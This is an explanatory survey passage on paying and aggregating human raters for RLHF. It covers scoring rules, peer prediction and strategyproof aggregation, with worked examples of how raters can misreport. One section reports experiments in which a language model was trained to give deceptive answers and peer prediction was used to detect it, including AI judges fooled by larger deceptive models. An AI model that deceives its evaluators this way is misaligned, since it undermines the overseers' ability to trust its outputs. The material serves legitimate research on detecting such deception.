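Hao and Duan describe raters who want to pull the system towards their own preferences, but their model assumes these raters aim to accumulate weight instead. A rater who wants a particular result may be willing to give up some weight to get it.

Suppose a rater holds a fifth of the total weight and judges 50 pairs in a round. For one pair whose result they care about, they report 1 instead of their real belief of 0.7. This moves the group's average on that pair by 0.06 and adds an expected 0.09 to the rater's squared error there. Because the mechanism averages errors over all 50 pairs, at a step size of 0.12 they expect to lose about 0.02% of their weight. In the last round, a false report doesn't reduce their influence at all, because no later round uses the new weights.

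Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that weather forecasters who serve the public deliberately overstate low chances of rain, for instance reporting 25% when they believe 5%, because people dislike being surprised by rain. A scoring rule would have to outweigh that kind of motive to get honest reports, and a developer rarely knows how strong a rater's outside motives are.

### Where the outcomes come from

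Every version of this method needs outcomes that don't depend on the raters' reports. Hao and Duan assume that the developer learns which answer customers prefer in every pair. But customers normally see new answers from the updated model, so the developer would have to show them the original pairs as well. It could then train on the customers' choices, and would need the raters only to learn the preferences sooner.

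Updating the weights from only a random sample of pairs requires collecting fewer outcomes. Raters still have an incentive to be honest if they can't tell which pairs are in the sample. Gold questions can serve the same purpose, but a rater who recognises them can answer them carefully to gain weight and then misreport on everything else.

The choice of outcome also determines what counts as accuracy. Hao and Duan treat a rater's own preference as an estimate of what customers will prefer. A rater who knows their taste is unusual will do better by predicting the customers' choice than by reporting their own, so the developer collects forecasts of popularity. In the earlier paracetamol example, customers might prefer the sympathetic answer that wrongly calls a double dose safe. A rater with medical training who reports that the blunt warning is better would then lose influence in every such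 round, while a rater fooled by the sympathetic answer would gain it.

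## Scoring raters against one another

A developer with no outcome to check reports against can still compare raters' reports with each other. Peer prediction pays each rater according to how their reports relate statistically to other raters' reports, so it can reward only what raters see in common.

### Paying for agreement

In the simplest version, called output agreement, a rater earns a bonus whenever their verdict on an item matches another rater's. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and two careful raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If both instead say "good" every time without reading the outputs, they always agree, so they earn more than they would by rating carefully.

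Paying for agreement can also penalise an honest rater when the other rater is honest. Suppose 90% of the outputs are good. When a rater finds an output bad, the chance that it really is bad is only 31%, because good outputs are more common. The chance that the other rater also says "bad" is 38%, so the first rater can expect to earn more by saying "good". *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which output agreement is truthful: whatever verdict one rater reaches, the other rater's most likely verdict must be the same.

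### Two early designs

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first peer prediction method in 2005. Raters give only a verdict, and the developer converts it into a forecast of what another rater will say. In the example with 90% good outputs, a rater who finds an output good should expect the other rater to say "good" 78% of the time, and one who finds it bad should expect 62%. The developer therefore treats "good" and "bad" as forecasts of 78% and 62%, and scores the forecast against the other rater's verdict with a proper scoring rule. If the other rater is honest, a rater who finds the output bad gets the highest expected score by saying "bad", because they believe the 62% forecast.

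To calculate these forecasts, the developer must already know how common good outputs are and how accurate the raters are. Honesty is also only one of several equilibria, and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that it typically isn't the best paid. Under the quadratic rule, honest raters in this example lose an average of 0.19 from their fixed payment, while raters who all say "good" lose only 0.05. None of them would gain by switching, because a lone rater who said "bad" would lose 0.15.

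Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, the developer doesn't need to know these figures. Each rater gives a verdict and also predicts what share of raters will give each verdict. The verdict then earns

$$\log \frac{\text{share of raters who gave this verdict}}{\text{share that raters predicted}}$$

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. Raters gain when their verdict is more common than the group predicted, even if it is still a minority view. With 90% good outputs and many honest raters, a rater who finds an output bad expects to gain 0.13 by saying "bad" and to lose 0.31 by saying "good", although most of the others will probably say "good".

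Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, explain why this method is hard to use for paid judgements. Honesty is the equilibrium that pays raters the most, but this is guaranteed only as the number of raters per item grows without limit, and each extra rater costs money. A later version works for small groups, but it pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer.

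Some evidence suggests that the truth serum affects what people report. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey that asked psychologists anonymously about their own questionable research practices. Psychologists whose survey used the truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to make blind agreement worthless without asking for predictions. They compare how often two raters agree on a shared item with how often they would agree by chance, given how freely each says "good" elsewhere. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the shares of "good" verdicts that the two raters give on other items, the payment for the shared item is

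$$(1 \text{ if they agree, otherwise } 0) - \bigl[g_1 g_2 + (1-g_1)(1-g_2)\bigr]$$

When good and bad outputs are equally common and raters are 80% accurate, the average payments are as follows:

| What both raters do | Agreement on the shared item | Agreement expected anyway | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
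| Read and report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The last strategy scores the same as honesty, but it is risky because a rater who reports the opposite while the other rater is honest loses 0.18 on average.

This calculation needs each rater's verdicts on more than one item, because a single verdict doesn't show how often that rater says "good". The two raters also need some items that they don't share. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) gives a small example with four raters and four items. The first rater judges items 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, the third 2 and 4, and the fourth 3 and 4.

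Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. They assume that careful raters are right more than half the time and that raters can't tell the items apart before reading them. For raters with accuracy $p$, the average honest payment is

$$2(2p-1)^2 \times (\text{share of good outputs}) \times (\text{share of bad outputs})$$

The paper's closed form omits the 2. If 90% of outputs are good, the payment falls from 0.18 to 0.065. So as a model improves, the developer has to pay raters more per point to keep careful reading worthwhile.

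Everyone tossing coins is still an equilibrium, since a rater gains nothing by reading if nobody else reads. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted raters can remove this equilibrium, even if the developer doesn't know who they are. If a rater has a 5% chance of being compared with a trusted colleague and everyone else is tossing coins, the rater earns 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.009 per item by reading. The bonus would have to be 20 times as large to reward effort as much as when everyone reads.

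Another difficulty is that the payment is designed for raters who see only "good" or "bad", while quality comes in degrees. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines raters who choose a cutoff to turn a finer impression into a yes or no. Methods that elicit truthful reports when signals are simple can then fail.

For example, suppose raters' impressions of quality follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two raters, and the developer's standard should pass 80% of outputs. A rater who finds an output barely good enough expects a colleague to pass it 69% of the time. This is below the usual 80%, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment makes "bad" the better report. If everyone responds this way, the cutoff keeps rising until only half of the outputs pass. A developer who needs a fixed standard would therefore have to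 check the cutoff against expert verdicts.

### Three linked comparisons

Comparisons don't fit Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumptions, because the result of one is evidence about the others. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on this link.

Suppose rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. If rater 1 prefers A to B, they should expect C to do better against B than against A. Rater 1 therefore receives a bonus for matching rater 2 and a penalty for matching rater 3:

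$$\text{payment} = s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the rater chooses the first output in their pair and −1 if they choose the second. When everyone knows the true ranking and A is better than B, there are three possibilities:

| True ranking | Rater 2 chooses | Rater 3 chooses | Rater 1 earns for choosing A | Rater 1 earns for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | C | C | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C | A | 2 | −2 |
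| A, B, C | B | A | 0 | 0 |

If these rankings are equally likely, a rater earns 2/3 on average by being honest and loses 2/3 by lying. If each rater is right only 80% of the time, an honest rater still earns 0.24. Raters who always choose the first output earn nothing, because the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C by a larger majority than in either of the other comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition. Under it, honest reporting pays raters more than any other equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, except reversing every report, which pays the same. Chen and colleagues don't rule out equilibria that pay more when raters use different strategies, but these would be harder to coordinate.

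Each rater needs to make only one comparison, so this payment doesn't require a bundle from every rater. But the developer has to collect linked comparisons, which can mean up to six times as many comparisons as it planned. If it normally generates two answers per prompt, it also has to generate a third answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on the sushi rankings of 249 people. More than 75% would have received a positive average payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. They also tested a version for social networks, which rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with a non-friend. They used data from the music site Last.fm on who listened to Lady Gaga. Honest reports would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones close to zero. Both tests used existing data, so they don't show how people behave when they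 know the rule.

For the main sushi test, they also chose a fairly uniform group of women aged 30 to 49, mostly from one part of Japan. The payment method relies on people broadly sharing a ranking. If one group wants the newest technology and another wants reliability, someone in the first group who expects to meet two people from the second may earn more by misreporting. The same could happen when people rate a chatbot's political answers.

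In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan present a related proposal for RLHF called Acyclic Peer Agreement. It takes both effort and honesty into account, but they had not yet proved its guarantees when they presented it.

### When pay is not proportional to the score

These payments make honesty the best strategy for a rater who wants the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues showed that this can stop being true if a developer instead pays a bonus for scoring above a certain level or drops the lowest-scoring raters.

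Suppose the developer scores a rater on two items, using each in turn to estimate the agreement expected on the other. If raters are 80% accurate and the two verdicts are equally common, an honest rater has a 5% chance of the lowest possible score, −1. A rater who always says "good" never gets that score. Raters who would lose their job for scoring −1 may therefore prefer to answer "good" every time without reading the items, even though honest rating earns a higher score on average.

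High bonuses cause the opposite problem under the peer truth serum, a method that pays more for agreement on a rare verdict. In the example with 90% good outputs, honest raters say "bad" 26% of the time. A match on "bad" earns 1/0.26, or 3.8, and a match on "good" earns 1.4. An honest rater earns an average of 1.17 per item, and a rater who always says "bad" earns 1. But the honest rater gets the top score on only 10% of items, while the rater who always says "bad" gets it on 26%. Always saying "bad" therefore pays more if only the top score earns a bonus.

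A lottery in which the score sets the chance of winning, like the one Danz and colleagues tested, solves this in principle, because everyone who wants the prize wants the highest average score. But luck hides much of the difference between careful and careless raters. For output agreement on 100 items, a single lottery makes the score a tenth as sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Running separate lotteries for separate groups of items recovers part of the loss. Many people misreported in Danz and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to test the lottery with real raters first.

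For questions with two possible verdicts, Zhang and colleagues also designed a payment called enforced agreement, which imposes a quota after raters have answered. If a rater says "good" 70 times in 100 and the target is 50, the developer switches 20 of those verdicts at random and then pays for agreement with other raters. Saying "good" more often no longer helps, and honest answers are best for any rater who prefers a higher score, provided that raters' verdicts are positively correlated. The developer uses the switched verdicts only for scoring and can keep the originals as data.

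In simulations with 50 raters based on real labels of chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus produced the desired effort at the lowest cost of the methods tested. The guarantee doesn't cover questions with more than two possible verdicts.

### Adjusting the price each round

A developer usually doesn't know how large the bonus must be to make raters read carefully. Liu and Chen's method tries several bonus levels, estimates how accurate raters are at each one, and increasingly uses the level that best balances accuracy and cost. Raters receive Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment multiplied by the current bonus.

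Without known answers, the developer estimates accuracy from how often raters agree. If two raters are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and agree on a share $m$ of items, their accuracy is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2m - 1}$$

Agreement of 68% implies 80% accuracy, and agreement of 58% implies 70%.

Raters could exploit this by working badly at low bonuses, so that the developer concludes it has to pay more. Liu and Chen therefore divide the raters into two groups and set each group's bonus using only the other group's reports, so no rater can raise their own future bonus by slacking. They prove that it is an equilibrium for raters to report honestly and make an effort on every item that isn't too demanding to judge, and that no other equilibrium pays them more.

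Learning the right bonus may take many rounds. The bound on total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. The accuracy estimate is too high if raters make the same mistakes.

### Reports before and after new information

Witkowski and Parkes (2012) proposed a method that works even if raters start with different beliefs. A rater forecasts the chance that another rater will find an output good, once before reading it and once after. If the forecast falls from 74% to 62%, the developer infers that the rater found the output bad. A proper scoring rule rewards both forecasts. The developer has to hide the output until the rater makes the first forecast, which takes extra time on every item.

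Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) instead measure how one person's report changes someone else's forecast. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes the method's three roles: source, target and expert. The expert predicts the target's answer, sees the source's answer, and then predicts again. The source's reward is the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score, and the expert earns money for accurate forecasts.

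In the example with 90% good outputs, an expert with no other information gives a 26% chance that the target will say "bad", and raises this to 38% if the source says "bad". A source who finds the output bad gains 0.037 on average by saying so and loses 0.036 by saying "good". The source can therefore gain without expecting the target to agree, as long as the source's report improves the expert's forecast.

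### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend this idea to a chain of forecasters. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a summary is accurate:

1. Raters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and state a probability that the summary is accurate.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
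3. The last few raters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast standing in for the truth.

If the final forecast is $q$, a forecast of $p$ scores $q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$. A rater who moves the forecast from 60% to 70% gains 0.066 if it ends at 80%, and loses 0.023 if it ends at 60%. If nobody moves the forecast, nobody earns anything for improvement.

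The final rater has seen every earlier forecast and has some evidence of their own, so their forecast should be the best available guide to the truth. An early rater could try to mislead later raters, but enough independent evidence from those raters should outweigh the attempt. Raters who report too close to the end for later evidence to outweigh theirs receive the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there is a large pool of informed raters who are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the truth. These conditions are hard to meet when people judge AI outputs, where raters often make the same mistakes. The developer also gets one combined forecast rather than a set of independent verdicts.

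*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes this design as a form of sequential peer prediction rather than a true market. It is more sceptical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out according to their own final price, because nothing ties that price to an underlying value. The organisers of one market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled it on final prices because the replications took too long, and the market was right 75% of the time. Its accuracy doesn't show that self-settling markets work, because the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay.

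### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu and colleagues used Schoenebeck and Yu's method to score AI models' answers. The answering models act as sources and targets, and a smaller model acts as the expert. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict other models' answers. The reasoning is that a model that understands a problem can often help predict the mistakes of one that doesn't, while the reverse is harder.

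In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to give deceptive answers, then trained again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In other tests, peer prediction was better at identifying deceptive answers when the answering model was much larger than the expert, including when it was over 100 times the size. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

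In the training experiment, only one of the four answering models was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest attempts. The theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that coordinate. They also assume either that the models share prior beliefs or that the pool is large and varied. Models trained on similar data could share a false belief, and a model that repeated it would help the expert predict the others' answers.

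In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask an AI model whether two texts come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article, which is a simpler question than which text is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model classifies correctly, plus the same share for mismatched pairs, minus 1. A model that always answers "same source" gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, much as blind agreement earns nothing under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

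On translations and summaries, a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one faulty text about 70% to 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. On scientific peer reviews, the figure was only 54%. On one set of summaries, the method stayed above 70% after the researchers altered capital letters or inserted meaningless patterns, while an AI judge with access to a reference fell to between 54% and 67%.

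But a text can also score well by including many details from the source that no reader needs. Robertson and Koyejo did not test models that deliberately exploit this. Neither they nor Qiu and colleagues paid human raters, so both studies are evidence about scoring AI answers rather than about how paid raters behave.

### When people learn to coordinate

Gao and colleagues published the main experiment with people in 2014, and its results were discouraging. They recruited more than 3,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a game in groups of three or four, for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, every player in a group secretly received a sweet from the same house. There were two kinds of sweet, and each was more common at one type of house than at the other. Players then claimed to have one kind, and their bonus depended on one another's claims. They could see past claims but could not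 talk.

Gao and colleagues describe one payment rule under which players earned $1.20 or $1.50 a round when they all made the same claim, depending on the claim, while honesty earned an average of $0.91. Under payments of this kind, most players learned to make the same claim whatever they had received. The researchers then changed the rules so that making identical claims either was no longer an equilibrium or paid less than honesty. Players stopped coordinating on identical claims but did not become honest. Most players were consistently truthful when the bonus didn't depend on other players.

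This is strong evidence against assuming that people will choose the honest equilibrium just because it exists. However, the experiment used an older payment rule, related to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's, not Dasgupta and Ghosh's. Players also knew which sweet they had without effort. Peer prediction may be more useful when raters would otherwise not read the outputs, but this experiment couldn't test that.

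### Shared cues

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule pays nothing for giving every item the same verdict, but raters can still coordinate on something that varies between items. Liu and Chen give the example of raters who say "good" for even-numbered items and "bad" for odd-numbered ones. They always agree, and the agreement expected by chance is only 0.50, so they earn 0.50 per item. Honest raters with 80% accuracy earn 0.18. Giving raters random sets of items and shuffling the item numbers prevents this particular scheme.

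The developer can't shuffle the length of an output. Suppose half of the outputs are long, length is unrelated to quality, and raters call every long output good. They also earn 0.50, without having to coordinate. A rater who reads carefully while the others follow length earns nothing, because the careful rater's verdicts are unrelated to theirs.

A few trusted raters are not enough when the other raters simply choose the longer answer. The effect of trusted raters on lazy equilibria depends on the assumption that a rater who makes no effort gives verdicts unrelated to the output. When the other raters choose by length, careful reading pays better only if the chance of being compared with a trusted rater is above 74%, even if reading takes no effort. The developer can instead include gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse, or choose outputs of similar length.

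### Correct verdicts that few raters reach

Peer prediction can reward a minority verdict. When 90% of outputs are good, honest raters say "bad" 26% of the time, but a rater who finds an output bad expects a colleague to agree 38% of the time. Because 38% is higher than 26%, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment still rewards saying "bad". More accurate raters can also earn more. When both verdicts are equally common, a rater who is right 90% of the time earns 0.24 when scored against colleagues who are right 80% of the time.

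The problem arises when a rater knows something the others will miss. Suppose half of all verdicts are "good", but a program has a subtle security flaw that only one rater in ten notices. A rater who finds the flaw, and knows how easy it is to miss, expects to earn 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 by saying "bad" and +0.40 by saying "good". The Bayesian truth serum doesn't help if the other raters predict the usual share of "bad" verdicts, because "bad" will then be less common than predicted.

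A developer can reduce this problem by comparing specialists only with other specialists. It can also let raters submit evidence, such as an input that triggers the flaw, and pay for any evidence an adjudicator confirms, whatever the other raters said.

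## Raters who want to change the model

A bonus has little influence on a rater who cares more about how the trained model behaves than about money. The developer can instead look for an aggregation rule that gives such a rater no reason to lie.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five raters score how cautious a model should be about medical questions, from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the mean. Their ideal scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the result is 5.2 if everyone is honest. The rater whose ideal is 9 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. If only the rater whose ideal is 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6, that rater's ideal.

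The median is 5, and it stays at 5 even if both of these raters report 10. The rater whose ideal is 9 can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which moves the result further from 9. The rater whose ideal is 5 already has what they want. No rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, so the median is strategyproof here.

This depends on each rater having one ideal score and liking a result less the further it is from that ideal in either direction, which Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls single-peaked preferences. Suppose instead that the rater whose ideal is 9 thinks a half-cautious answer is the worst of all, because it gives dangerous instructions and a false sense of safety. If that rater therefore prefers 4 to 5, they can get 4 by reporting 0.

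With an even number of raters, averaging the two middle scores also lets a rater gain by misreporting. If the ideals are 2, 4, 6 and 9, honest reports give a result of 5, but the rater whose ideal is 6 can raise it to 6 by reporting 8. Always using the lower of the two middle scores removes this incentive.

Hao and Duan nevertheless prove that the median is untruthful. Their raters want to gain weight in the system, and their version of the median gives weight only to a rater whose report is selected. The rater whose ideal is 9 can't be selected if they report 9, but might be if they report 5. If all five raters report the same number, even one that none of them believes, no rater gains by changing their report alone, because a different report couldn't be the median.

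So the two results concern the same rule but assume that raters have different aims. Hao and Duan's proof also shows only that such an agreement would be stable, not that raters would reach it. A developer who uses the median should avoid rewarding raters for having their score selected.

### The Borda count

Raters compare outputs more often than they score them. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. An option's total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters.

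Training a reward model on everyone's comparisons produces a similar result. Training adjusts the rewards until each output's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If raters compare every pair equally often, the outputs with the most wins get the highest rewards. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count, even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

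The Borda count gives raters a reason to lie about outputs they don't want. Suppose five raters all rank C last, but three prefer A to B and two prefer B to A.

| What the raters report | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B's two supporters say that C beats A | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| A's three supporters also say that C beats B | 6 | 4 | 5 |

When B's supporters lie, B overtakes A, even though a majority prefers A. They don't have to lie about B, so checking their verdicts on B wouldn't reveal the lies. If A's supporters retaliate, A wins again, but the reward model ranks C above B.

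Training matches the Borda count exactly only under certain conditions. Stanford gives a version for direct preference optimization, in which an answer's score is its chance of beating an answer drawn from the starting model. If the developer compares some kinds of answer more often than others, or different groups of raters judge different pairs, training no longer follows that rule and may not follow any recognisable rule.

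### How one rater can ruin the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies $k$ raters who each have their own reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as detail and warmth. Each rater judges $n$ pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that they prefer one answer to the other. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and judges the pairs as if those weights were their own. The rater wants the trained model to do well by their true weights, while the developer wants the highest average reward across all raters, which economists call social welfare.

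In one of their examples, rater 1 values only detail and rater 2 values only warmth:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A developer who maximises the total will choose A. But suppose rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so its total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. Rater 1 gets 0.75 from B instead of the 0.5 they would have got from A.

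The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of whoever does worst. Suppose rater 2 gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Then A is worth 0.5 to both raters, while B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and 0.375 to rater 2, so the method picks A. If rater 1 pretends to get nothing from A, the method picks B, which rater 1 prefers, so raters can gain by pretending to be the worst off.

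A single rater who lies can also destroy almost all of the value. Suppose four raters each value answer A at 1, while answer B is worth 0.01 to a fifth rater and nothing to the others. B also contains a lot of rhyme, which nobody cares about. The fifth rater claims to care only about rhyme, and four times as strongly as the others care about anything, which is the strongest claim the method allows. If B contains slightly more rhyme than A contains of what the others want, B appears to be worth slightly more than A. The developer therefore chooses B, and the true total value is 0.01 instead of 4.

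Scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would stop this attack, because B would then appear to be worth only about 1. Rater 1's lie about warmth would still work, though. Their false weights would shrink to 0.71 and −0.71, but B would still beat A by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why strategyproofness can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With five raters the limit is 20%, and collecting more data doesn't raise it.

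The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which covers voting rules that don't involve chance and can select at least three different options. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. To apply this to RLHF, the researchers turn an election into a training problem:

1. They treat each option as an answer with its own separate feature, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking.
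2. Each rater's favourite is worth 1, their second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing.
3. They run the RLHF method on these preferences and treat the answer it chooses as the winner of the election.

If the RLHF method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule. The theorem then implies that either the rule always follows the same rater or at most two of the answers can ever win.

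A method that always follows one rater can choose a poor answer for the group. Suppose there are five raters and the method always follows rater 1, whose favourite answer is worth 1 to rater 1 and almost nothing to the other four. Another answer is worth 0.99 to rater 1 and 1 to each of the others. The method chooses rater 1's favourite, with a total value of about 1, although the other answer has a total value of 4.99. A method that can only ever choose between two answers can also do badly, because all the raters may consider both of them nearly worthless.

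Making the rule partly random doesn't avoid the limit. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule involving chance can only mix dictatorships with rules restricted to two options. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. This compromise has a total value of 4.95, while each favourite has a total value of about 1. The dictatorships always choose a favourite, and if there are many possible compromises, the two-option rules will almost never include the right one.

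A developer can reach the $1/k$ limit by picking one of the $k$ raters at random and following their preferences, at least when no answer has a negative value to anyone. Each rater then has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite answer, and they value that answer at least as much as the best compromise.

### The pessimistic median

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can set each feature independently, for example by combining any level of detail with any level of warmth. This assumption excludes the elections used in the proof, where choosing more of one answer means choosing less of another. It also excludes many real trade-offs, such as Stanford's example of a highly helpful answer that necessarily carries some risk of harm.

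Under this assumption, they propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Score each possible model by its lowest value across those medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

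The last step is the pessimistic part, which guards against a model that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

If the estimates were exact, only the sign of each median would matter. Suppose the raters' weights on humour are −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1, so the model should be as humorous as possible. A rater who likes humour gains nothing by exaggerating, and the two who dislike it cannot make the median negative. With limited data, an estimate can have the wrong sign, so a rater with a weak preference may gain slightly by exaggerating it. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof.

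Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{gain from misreporting} \le \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad \text{loss of welfare} \le \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. The factor $\kappa$ is large if a rater's comparisons reveal little about some ways the model could behave, and $\kappa^{*}$ measures the same thing for the best model only. Halving the bound on the gain from misreporting takes four times as many comparisons from each rater.

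Reducing the loss of welfare takes much more data. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To halve both terms, the developer needs four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many comparisons in total. These are upper bounds, so the real requirement may be smaller.

The first term also depends on the median being close to the mean when there are many raters. This holds if their weights are spread symmetrically, but can fail otherwise. Suppose 60% of raters like humour slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% hate it, with a weight of −5. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −1.94. The algorithm would choose as much humour as possible, even though welfare would be highest with as little as possible. Recruiting more raters wouldn't change that.

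The method also needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate individual weights, which is feasible for frequent raters. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 5,373 comparisons from each of the five busiest raters in a dataset of summaries. Their best personalised reward models predicted those raters' other choices better than one model trained on everyone's data. With only a few comparisons from a person, the range of plausible weights would be very wide.

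### Worst cases and ordinary data

The $1/k$ limit means that a developer cannot promise both strategyproofness and good results for every possible set of preferences, but it doesn't show that a strategyproof method usually loses that much. The proof relies on raters whose favourites are nearly worthless to everyone else. With five raters, if each rater's favourite is worth 1 to them and 0.8 to each of the others, and the best compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone, following a random rater gives a total of 4.2, which is 93% of the best possible total of 4.5.

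Similarly, An and Du argue that in mechanism design generally, worst-case guarantees can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They also warn that methods which work well on ordinary data can fail once people adapt to them. The rhyme example is therefore harder to dismiss than the $1/k$ limit, because a strategic rater can look for a feature to exploit, while nobody chooses the honest preferences that make a strategyproof method perform badly.

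*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested a strategyproof method called random dictatorship, which gives each person an equal chance of deciding. It used four datasets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. On all four datasets, the method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare.

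One reason is that people in the kidney and food data mostly differed in how strongly they felt, not in which side they took. People took opposing sides more often on trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some people were worse off with the chatbot model than with one that chose at random, but this also happened under the method that maximised total welfare.

Wojtowicz and colleagues had to estimate people's preferences from their choices, using only 15 features for the chatbot answers. If people cared about something those features missed, the true loss could be larger. The test also doesn't show how people would have answered if they had wanted to steer the result.

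### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons regardless of who made them, can approach a strategyproof voting rule. This happens as raters' choices become deterministic, meaning they always choose the answer they prefer.

Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B, and the trained model learns to give A 60% of the time. Every vote for A makes A more likely, so a rater who prefers A has no reason to vote for B. A model that scores answers by a few features can't match the percentages on every prompt. But training matches them on average, in a way that gives each person the same total benefit as if the developer had picked a random rater for each prompt and followed that rater's choice.

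Raters can exaggerate their preferences unless their choices are deterministic, meaning that they always choose the output they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest rater who mildly prefers A sometimes chooses B, but would have more influence by choosing A every time. If all raters always choose the output they prefer, none can exaggerate further, but the comparisons no longer show how strong their preferences are. Real raters often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, so their choices are only approximately deterministic.

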